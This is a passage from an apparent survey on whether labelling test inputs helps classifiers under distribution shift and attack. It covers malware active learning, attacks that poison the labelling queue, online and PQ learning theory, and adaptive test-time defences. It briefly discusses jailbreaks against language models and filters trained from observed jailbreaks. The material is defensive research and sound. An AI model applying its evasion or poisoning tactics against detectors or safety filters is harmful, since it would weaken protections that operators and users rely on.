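The rows aren't comparable, since the tests use different data and different false positive rates (0.5% in the first, 1% in the last two). Within each row, a fairly small number of labels recovers much of the accuracy the detector would otherwise lose. But 10% of the Windows files is still about 6,000 files a month, far more than the quotas in the Android test by Chen, Ding and Wagner.

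More labels don't always help. On a second collection of Android apps, from 2020 and 2021, the method of Chen, Ding and Wagner missed about 28% of malware with 50, 100 or 200 labels a month, and 21% with 400.

The monthly quotas also leave out the labels used to train the first classifier. Chen, Ding and Wagner started with 30,533 labelled apps from 2012, while 50 labels a month over the 66 months of testing add up to 3,300. *SEED* (2026) reports that on two of three malware collections their method does worse when only part of its data is labelled, whatever the monthly quota.

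Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested ten classifiers on Android apps from 2021 to 2024, with up to 400 labels a month. Even with 400 labels, about 12% of the apps that arrived each month, every method's F1 score declined over the 30 months of testing. They found no such decline on the two older datasets that Chen, Ding and Wagner had used, so the earlier results may be partly due to easier data.

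### Which inputs to label

Labels are of little use if the system requests them for the wrong files. In June 2014, both Chen, Ding and Wagner's method and the best earlier method missed every sample of Mecor, a ransomware family that accounted for 47% of the missed malware that month. Both methods had a quota of 200 labels a month. The new method selected some Mecor samples for labelling, and its F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month. The earlier method selected none, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year.

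That older method used uncertainty sampling, which picks the inputs closest to the classifier's boundary between labels. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues also found that it caught 17 percentage points less malware than their complete method at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Their complete method sends reviewers the most suspicious of the files that would otherwise count as harmless.

A labeling method that finds many attacks doesn't necessarily choose the best inputs for retraining. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues report that in 2014 experiments by Nissim and colleagues, two new ways of choosing files gave reviewers more malware than uncertainty sampling did, but the retrained detectors were no better and sometimes worse. A hundred variants of one known program may all be malicious but add very little useful information for training.

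Both uncertainty sampling and the review of flagged inputs depend on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong. Herzog and colleagues tested this and found that, at every quota, the method with the highest F1 score differed from the one whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. They also withheld each classifier's least confident answers, and for most classifiers this lowered the F1 score of the remaining answers. One well-known method measures how far an app lies from the centre of each known family, on the assumption that errors lie far from all of them. On the newer data, its errors were concentrated among apps at ordinary distances, which the method would not send to an analyst.

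Herzog and colleagues studied ordinary changes in software, not attackers trying to look ordinary, as in the adaptive attacks on detectors described earlier. Confidence would presumably be an even worse guide to which inputs need labels against such an attacker.

Random selection doesn't have this weakness, and its labels can also help with retraining. On the Windows data, Minnei and colleagues found that labelling and retraining on a random 1% of files raised the share of malware caught from 57% to 67%, better than every other selection method except BADGE. On the Android data, a random 1% left the detector slightly worse than with no retraining. The researchers attribute such losses to small batches that happen to be unrepresentative.

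### Late, wrong and missing labels

A correct label may come too late to help much. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues cite a study in which antivirus software detected only 66% of malware within 24 hours, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. Researchers often overlook this delay and train on labels that nobody could have had at the time. When Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues did the same, their detector without reviews appeared to catch 91% of malware instead of 72%.

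They also measured how delays in labeling affect detection. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 92% with correct labels available immediately, 84% with labels available a week after each file first appeared, and 80% with a four-week delay. It caught 76% with only the labels the scanners had given so far. *ActDroid* (2024) likewise reports that design choices that ignore the delay can be misleading, but that active learning can make up for the lost accuracy.

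Occasional mistakes by reviewers do less damage. When the simulated reviewer recognised only 90% of malicious files and mislabelled 5% of harmless ones, the detector with 80 reviews a day caught 82% of malware instead of 89%. These errors were random, so the simulation doesn't cover an attacker who designs malware to deceive analysts and could cause them to make the same mistake on a whole family.

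The labels that these experiments treat as ground truth can also change. Among files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost that many. The label of a file that looks harmless today is therefore much less certain than the label of a file that most scanners already flag as malicious.

A classifier can label new files itself and retrain on the answers it is most confident in, which is cheaper than using expert labels. Minnei and colleagues found that doing this without any expert labels was usually worse than not retraining. On the Windows data, the share of malware caught fell from 57% to between 47% and 52%, because the classifier learned from its own mistakes. Its labels did help when experts had first labelled 1% or 2% of the files. *ADAPT* (2025) reports better results with a more elaborate version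 of self-labelling, but says that real labels may eventually become necessary.

In some settings, no one is allowed to label the inputs. For the private messages mentioned earlier, both a random audit and a review of flagged inputs would require someone to read what users wrote. With Rejectron, only a computer has to process the messages. A platform could audit its public messages instead, but the error rate on those may differ from the rate on private messages.

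### Attackers who change their method after each update

The malware experiments replay existing files. The malware's writers were responding to the antivirus products of the day and couldn't respond to a detector that researchers built years later. Chen, Ding and Wagner explicitly leave evasion attacks out of their study. The results therefore show that labels help a detector keep up with past changes in malware, but not how long each update would work against attackers trying to defeat that detector.

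According to *Trident* (2026), malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, which lets them check before release whether a program will evade detection.

Dai and colleagues propose a standard for defences in this situation. They object that the usual definition of robustness ignores what happens after an attack succeeds, and they want to know how quickly the defender recovers. Let $\delta_k$ be the error the defender can tolerate on known types of attack, and $\delta_u$ the larger error it can tolerate on a new type. When a new type appears, a *resilient* defence must keep its error below $\delta_k$ on the old types and below $\delta_u$ on the new one. Within a short time $\Delta t$, it must bring the error on the new type down to $\delta_k$. Throughout, it must remain accurate on unaltered inputs.

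If the recovery time $\Delta t$ is a week and the attacker has a new method ready every week, the error on the attacks in use can stay near $\delta_u$ indefinitely, even though the defence meets the definition. Whether that is acceptable depends on $\delta_u$, and current defences do badly on attacks they weren't built for. Dai and colleagues cite a benchmark with a wide range of attacks, on which the best defence had 3.3% robust accuracy against the attack it handled worst. The updates may still be worthwhile if inventing a new method takes the attacker more effort than labelling a few examples takes the defender.

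Researchers have tried the same approach against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a language model's safety rules. *Rapid Response* (2024) starts from a few observed jailbreaks, generates many similar ones and uses them to train a filter. The updated filter substantially reduced the success of further attacks, including kinds it had not seen, while the system refused only modestly more harmless requests. The tests used a ready-made benchmark, so they don't show what happens when attackers study each new filter. Someone also has to notice the first few jailbreaks, and *Rapid Response* lists real-time detection among the problems that need more research.

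Attackers can also exploit the labelling itself. Chen, Ding and Wagner warn that an attacker could submit apps designed to look uncertain, so that the system selects them for labelling. Even if the analyst labels them correctly, retraining on them may shift the classifier's boundary just enough to let other malware through. They know of no solution, and say that every active learning method for malware shares the risk. A simpler attack would be to fill the queue with odd but harmless apps. In their experiment, 200 such apps would have used up a month's labelling quota. Random selection would be harder to manipulate in this way.

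### When the correct label follows every answer

Getting labels sooner would reduce the damage between updates. In the extreme case, the learner gets the correct label for free immediately after each input. Theorists have studied this case as online learning, where an attacker may choose each input after seeing how the learner handled the previous ones.

Li and colleagues (2011) study learners that "know what they know", which may say "don't know" but must not give a wrong answer. Sayedi and colleagues (2010) allow some mistakes and examine how many "don't know" answers each mistake can save. Goldwasser and colleagues, who describe both lines of work, point out that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn in these settings.

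The attacker can always find another uncertain input. Suppose 0 is known to be positive and 1 negative, so one end of the positive interval lies between them. The attacker sends 0.5. Both labels are still possible, so whichever one the learner gives, the attacker can choose an interval for which it is wrong. If the correct label turns out to be negative, the end must lie between 0 and 0.5, and the attacker sends 0.25. After 20 rounds, the learner has located the end to within a millionth, but it has given a wrong answer or no answer 20 times, and the attacker can keep halving the gap indefinitely.

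If the line has only a million possible values, a learner that may never be wrong could have to say "don't know" nearly a million times, because until it has seen a positive input, any new value might be the first positive one. A learner that always guesses can keep its mistakes to about 40. It predicts the label that is correct under most of the intervals still possible, so each mistake rules out at least half of them, and there are only about $5\times10^{11}$ intervals to begin with.

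Rejectron can learn intervals even on a continuous line without any test labels. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that their setting seems easier than the online one. In their setting, the attacker has to move first, and the learner isn't penalized for rejecting the attacker's inputs. In online learning, every "don't know" counts against the learner, including those that an attacker forces. The impossibility result therefore has little bearing on an operator who doesn't mind refusing suspicious inputs, but it does show that labels that arrive promptly can't be relied on by themselves to eventually end errors and refusals.

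### Whether there are enough attacks to justify the cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies shouldn't build robust classifiers, because they face too few attacks. They compare an ordinary classifier with accuracy $A$, which every attack fools, with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by $z$. If attacks make up a share $p$ of the inputs and all errors cost the same, the robust classifier is the better choice only if

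$$z < A\,p$$

If a classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a company should give up less than one percentage point of accuracy for robustness. If 100 in a million inputs are attacks, it should give up less than a hundredth of a point. A robust classifier that loses a full point would then be worthwhile only if an attack did about 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues accept that attacks sometimes do that much damage, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad.

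Their calculation is about robust classifiers, which have different drawbacks from labels. Reviewing flagged inputs doesn't make the classifier less accurate, and an operator can stop at any time. In the example with a million inputs, finding each attack takes about 112 labels, so the review is worthwhile if stopping an attack is worth more than those labels cost. Stopping a file that would let an intruder into a company's network could easily be worth that much, but stopping one more spam advertisement probably wouldn't be. If only ten of the million inputs were attacks, finding each one would take about 1,100 labels, because the number of false alarms would stay the same.

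An operator can't do this calculation without knowing how common attacks are, and a small audit won't give a reliable estimate if attacks are rare. But labels also reveal ordinary errors, which are usually far more frequent. If a classifier gets 5% of its inputs wrong, a random audit of 3,000 would find about 150 mistakes, and correcting those may justify the expense even if none was an attack.

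## Whether checking against test inputs makes extra labels unnecessary

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that checking a classifier against the unlabelled inputs it receives in use can keep errors rare, provided that the system may refuse some inputs and that the rule behind the correct labels hasn't changed. Whether this makes labels on those inputs unnecessary depends on what the check has to establish. Researchers use "verifying a classifier" in several senses, and a classifier that passes one check can fail another.

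### What different checks establish

Goodfellow and Papernot's *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) contrasts testing with verification. Testing a classifier means running it on a set of inputs and counting its mistakes, while verifying it means giving a convincing argument that it won't misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances. If a test finds 20 inputs that cause mistakes, we know there are at least 20, but a security guarantee requires an upper bound on their number.

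A robustness certificate is verification in this sense, because it covers every allowed change to one input. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list in advance all the natural inputs around which a classifier should keep its answer, and that the small distances used are somewhat arbitrary. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) observe in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* that a classifier giving every input the same label would be certified everywhere but may be useless.

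They propose a *robustly reliable* learner, whose guarantee also covers correctness. For each input, the learner either abstains or outputs a label and a radius $\eta$. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker moved the input by less than $\eta$ and the correct rule is in the learner's class of classifiers. The best possible learner of this kind guarantees a label with radius $\eta$ if every classifier in the class that fits all the training data gives that label to every point closer than $\eta$ to the input.

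In the earlier example of an unknown positive interval, with positive training inputs at 2, 3 and 4 and negative ones at 0 and 6, every interval that fits these labels contains everything from 2 to 4. The learner can therefore answer "positive" on 3.2, with a radius of 0.8, but it abstains on 5. It needs no test labels and doesn't look at the other test inputs. But if all the training inputs are negative, the intervals that fit them disagree about every new input, so the learner abstains on all of them.

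Measuring the error on labelled examples shows whether answers are correct, but only on average and only for the distribution the examples came from. It requires no assumption about the correct rule, and the number of labels needed doesn't depend on how complicated the classifier is. About 1,800 random labels are enough to estimate an error rate near 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

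A check against unlabelled test inputs counts the inputs whose correct answer the training labels leave open, and uses that count to infer how many mistakes there could be. It never observes a mistake directly. The inference assumes that one rule from a known class gives the correct labels both in training and in use.

### Accepting or refusing a whole test set

PQ learning decides input by input what to reject, and the general algorithms for it rely on learning problems that may have no efficient solution. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask for less and get faster algorithms. Their learner receives labelled training inputs from $P$ and unlabelled test inputs from $Q$. It then either refuses the whole test set or outputs a classifier $\hat f$ that answers on every input. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must meet two conditions:

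- If it outputs a classifier, then $\Pr_{x\sim Q}[\hat f(x)\neq f(x)]\le\epsilon$, where $f$ is the correct rule.
- If $Q$ is the same as $P$, it doesn't refuse.

Without the second condition, a learner could meet the first by refusing every test set. Klivans and colleagues show that any PQ learner can be turned into a learner of this kind, so the new task is no harder than PQ learning. To make it easier, they also assume that the training inputs follow a well-understood distribution, such as a Gaussian.

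Their simplest method works for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, and the training data show the direction of the boundary to within one degree. Then only the labels of points in two thin wedges along the boundary are uncertain. Each wedge is two degrees wide, so together they hold about 1.1% of ordinary inputs. A learner that tolerates 2% errors accepts the test set if no more than 2% of the test inputs fall in the wedges. If an attacker has put 30% of them there, the learner rejects the whole set.

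For these halfspaces, a selective classifier could also reject every input in the wedges. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* points out that this needs no test inputs. The classifier would reject about 1.1% of ordinary inputs and make no errors, whatever the attacker sent.

Neither approach works if the boundary may lie far from the centre. Suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary lies at distance 10 in an unknown direction. Practically no training input lies beyond it, so all the training labels are negative. About half the ordinary inputs are at least 10 from the centre, and any of them would be positive if the boundary lay in its direction. Rejecting every uncertain input would therefore reject about half of the ordinary ones.

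Klivans and colleagues instead label everything negative and check that the test inputs don't spread too far in any direction. For ordinary inputs, the squared distance from the centre along any direction averages 1. If it also averages 1 for the test inputs, at most 1% of them can lie 10 or more from the centre in any one direction, because each of those adds at least 100 to the sum of squares. If the fourth power of the distance also averages 3, as it does for ordinary inputs, the limit falls to 0.03%. An attacker who puts 5% of the test inputs beyond the boundary raises the average square in that direction to at least 5, and the learner rejects the set.

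Averages like these are called moments. For richer classes, such as decision trees, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels, uses its sign as the classifier, and refuses the test set unless the test set's moments match those of the training distribution. This works because the correct rule for these classes lies between two polynomials that almost coincide on ordinary inputs. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, the two polynomials also almost coincide on the test inputs, and the fitted polynomial stays close to both.

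These algorithms are fast by the standards of theory but far from practical for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, which gives about 3.7 trillion moments up to the fourth degree. Photographs also don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Test sets with a few strange inputs

Moment matching can reject a test set over a change so small that an operator would be unlikely to want to shut down the system for it. For example, if one test input in a million lies at distance 10,000, it adds 100 to an average square that should be 1.

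In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) deal with this by removing outliers before the check:

1. Find a polynomial $p$ of low degree whose square is much larger on average over the test inputs than over ordinary inputs.
2. Find a threshold beyond which test inputs heavily outnumber ordinary ones, and remove the test inputs for which $p^2$ exceeds it.
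3. Repeat until no such polynomial remains.

Each round removes mostly outliers, so few ordinary inputs are lost. For the remaining inputs, it is enough that no average square is too large, even if their moments don't match exactly.

The resulting learner accepts every test set whose total variation distance from the training distribution is at most $\theta$, and its error is then at most

$$O(\lambda)+2\theta+\epsilon$$

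where $\lambda$ is the smallest total that any one classifier in the class can reach when one adds its error rate on the training distribution to its error rate on the test distribution. If some classifier is always right, $\lambda$ is zero. With $\theta=2\%$ and $\epsilon=1\%$, the learner then tolerates an attacker who replaces 2% of the inputs, and at most 5% of its answers are wrong.

An attacker who replaces many more inputs can still get the whole set refused, which may be the goal of someone who wants to shut a filter down. PQ learning limits this damage because it still answers on most of the inputs the attacker did not replace.

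PQ learning does worse, however, when no classifier fits perfectly. The best guarantee for its errors and rejections is then of order $\sqrt\lambda$, while refusing whole test sets reduces the error to order $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1%, these are roughly 10% and 1%, ignoring constants. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner that can refuse whole test sets can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of $\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ depends on the test labels, an operator can't measure it without them.

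### What unlabelled inputs can't reveal

None of these guarantees requires the system to keep answering. If the training and test inputs have nothing in common, a PQ learner can reject every test input and still meet the definition.

This could easily happen without an attacker. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and every new image is slightly sharper. The old classifier may work just as well on the new images, but a learner given only unlabelled images may have to reject them all. If doctors label 500 of the new scans and find 10 errors, the hospital knows the error rate is probably between 1% and 4% and can keep using the classifier.

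A change in the correct answers is harder to notice. Suppose a platform changes its rules to forbid 5% of the pictures it used to allow, and users keep posting the same kinds of pictures. The test inputs look exactly like the training inputs, so a learner that meets the second condition of Klivans and colleagues must accept them, and its classifier will get 5% of them wrong. This doesn't contradict their theorems, because $\lambda$ reflects the change, but the operator would get no warning. With labels for 100 random test inputs, the operator would have an over 99% chance of finding at least one of these errors.

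Labels matter even more if the system isn't allowed to refuse any input. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by Ben-David and Urner that learning under covariate shift is intractable in the worst case. Unlabelled test inputs can be of very little help. For example, suppose there are a trillion possible inputs, half positive and half negative, in no discernible pattern. The training inputs are drawn from all of them, but the test inputs are either all positive or all negative, and the learner isn't told which.

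With 10,000 training inputs and 10,000 test inputs, the chance that even one test input also appears in the training data is about 1 in 10,000. Without such a match, the learner can only guess, and half the time it will get the entire test set wrong. A single test label would determine the labels of all 10,000 test inputs. The learner also can't detect the shift, because a random sample of the positive inputs looks just like a random sample of all inputs.

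### When labels save computation or other labels

Test labels can also replace a lot of computation. Klivans and colleagues consider monotone rules on strings of $d$ bits, where changing a bit from 0 to 1 never turns a positive input negative. Ordinary learning of such rules takes about $2^{\sqrt d}$ time, ignoring smaller factors. Any learner that must certify its classifier using only unlabelled test inputs needs $2^{\Omega(d)}$ time, where $\Omega(d)$ means at least some positive constant times $d$. If that constant is 1, then for 100 bits these times are about a thousand steps and about $10^{30}$ steps.

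Test labels close the gap. The learner can train in the ordinary way, ask for labels on a random sample of the test inputs, and reject the test set if the classifier gets too many wrong. This meets both conditions, and the number of labels doesn't grow with $d$. Klivans and colleagues note that ordinary learning always allows this kind of final check on fresh labelled data, but that their own setting doesn't.

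By contrast, an efficient learner for parities, the odd-or-even rules described earlier, can handle any shift in the inputs without test labels. So the unlabelled check is practical for some classes but not for others.

The number of labels a check requires also depends on the claim being checked. In 2021 Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification, in which a client checks whether a classifier from an untrusted supplier is nearly as accurate as the best one in some class. The client can easily measure the classifier's error, but it doesn't know how well the best one would do, so the supplier has to provide evidence that the client can check.

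For some classes, the client needs far fewer labelled examples for checking than for learning a classifier itself, but for at least one class it needs nearly as many. Mutreja and Shafer later proved that the number needed for checking must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, while the number needed for learning grows in proportion to $d$. If $d$ is 10,000, checking can reduce the number of examples by a factor of at most about 100, ignoring constants. The examples must come from the distribution that the claim is about, so a client who cares about performance in use still needs some test labels.

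### Neural networks that adapt to test inputs

The theorems on unlabelled test inputs give no useful guarantee for large neural networks, but designers have used the same idea to build defences that adjust the classifier after the test inputs arrive. Some theory supports this approach. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2021 that, against attackers with a limited budget, a learner that sees the test inputs can have a robust error that grows only linearly with the VC dimension. The best known bound without test inputs grew exponentially, though they had to compare their learner with a stricter benchmark.

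Such defences are hard to attack because the classifier depends on the attacker's inputs. An altered image that fools the current classifier may fail against the one the defence produces after seeing it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore simulates the defence. Its method is to attack the current classifier, let the defence adapt to the altered images, and then look for new images that fool both the old classifier and the adapted one. After several rounds, the images have to fool a collection of classifiers and are likely to fool the next one too.

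They tested several defences this way on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. RMC retrains the classifier on the stored training examples closest to each new input. DENT adjusts some of the network's parameters to make it more confident about the test inputs. DANN trains a network to label the training inputs correctly while making training and test inputs look alike in its inner layers. The last row of the table shows their own defence, which trains a new classifier on adversarial images for every batch.

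| Defence | Classifier alone | With the defence, against AutoAttack | With the defence, against the best attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary classifier | 0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained classifier | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, most robust classifier tested | 58.0% | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| DANN | 0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| New classifier for every batch | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

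*Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.*

DENT's designers reported gains of more than 20 percentage points against AutoAttack, but Chen and colleagues found changes from −0.6 to +2.4 points across seven classifiers. In those tests, the attacker had to pass on images in the order they arrived. An attacker who can collect images first and choose their order breaks DENT completely.

Training a new classifier for every batch held up best, raising robust accuracy by about 9 points, but the gain may owe little to the test inputs. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method works because the defender makes the random choices in training after the attacker has made the adversarial images. The attacker can't examine the new classifier and must rely on images made against ten similar ones, whereas the classifier in the "alone" column faced an attacker who knew everything about it. Training a network from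 scratch for every batch also takes a lot of computation. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) had reported similarly mixed results a few months earlier in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, where they broke previous defences of this type but also found evidence that the approach can help.

The same experiments tested URejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues that needs no labels, using a neural network trained on traffic signs. It worked against images from one standard attack, but images from another, which looked very similar to clean ones, got past it and caused many errors. It also rejected every image in a set with harmless changes, such as a slight increase in brightness. This is the needless refusal described in the scanner example.

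*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences that run an optimisation for each input, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network. Most treat inputs one at a time, so the results are more informative about the value of extra computation than about that of seeing a whole batch. The original papers had overstated robust accuracy for all nine defences. Four of the defences slightly lowered the robust accuracy of an already robust classifier, in one case from 49.3% to 43.8%. Another had a robust accuracy of 3.7%, compared with the published 51%, and took 518 times as long to run as the classifier alone.

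One defence did help a lot, raising an ordinary classifier's accuracy on adversarial examples from 0% to 33.7%. But it made the classifier 176 times slower, and many classifiers without any such defence do better.

In one of the nine cases, the test overstated robust accuracy because most of its images were clean. The designers made altered images against the underlying classifier and then tried them on the defended one, but the attack program returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the classifier. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% robust accuracy with that procedure. When they used images that the attack had altered as far as it could, the figure fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the classifier without the defence.

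These evaluations, from 2021 and 2022, show that in the particular designs they covered, access to test inputs gave neural networks much less protection than the designers believed. They don't contradict the theorems, which apply to simpler classes of classifier and allow the learner to refuse to classify an input.

### Which claims conflict

The claims about neural defences conflict. DENT's designers measured a gain of over 20 points, while Chen and colleagues measured the same quantity on the same kind of images and found a gain of under 3. The lower figure is more credible because each altered image that fools the defence is proof of a failure, whereas the higher figure may only reflect a weak attack.

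The theoretical results are compatible because they address different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee few errors for a learner that may refuse to answer, while Ben-David and Urner's result concerns a learner that must answer. Klivans and colleagues certify a classifier when the inputs have hardly changed. The PQ guarantee also covers inputs that have changed completely, but the learner may refuse them all. PAC verification compares a classifier with the best one available and assumes no shift in the inputs. A robustness certificate concerns the neighbourhood of one input and does not measure how often the classifier is right.

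People can still disagree about whether the assumptions hold in a particular system. For a filter that blocks illegal images, the correct rule may stay fixed for years, and refusing a strange picture does little harm, so the operator may need only a check without labels. A hospital can't refuse every scan from its new machine, and the diseases they show may change.

Test labels are the only direct way to find out whether the rule has stayed the same. A modest random sample is enough to find a large change, but not a rare attack. Where nobody may read the inputs, as with private messages, the operator has to assume that the rule hasn't changed and can't test this on the messages themselves. The unlabelled check may still be the best one available there, but its guarantee depends on that assumption.
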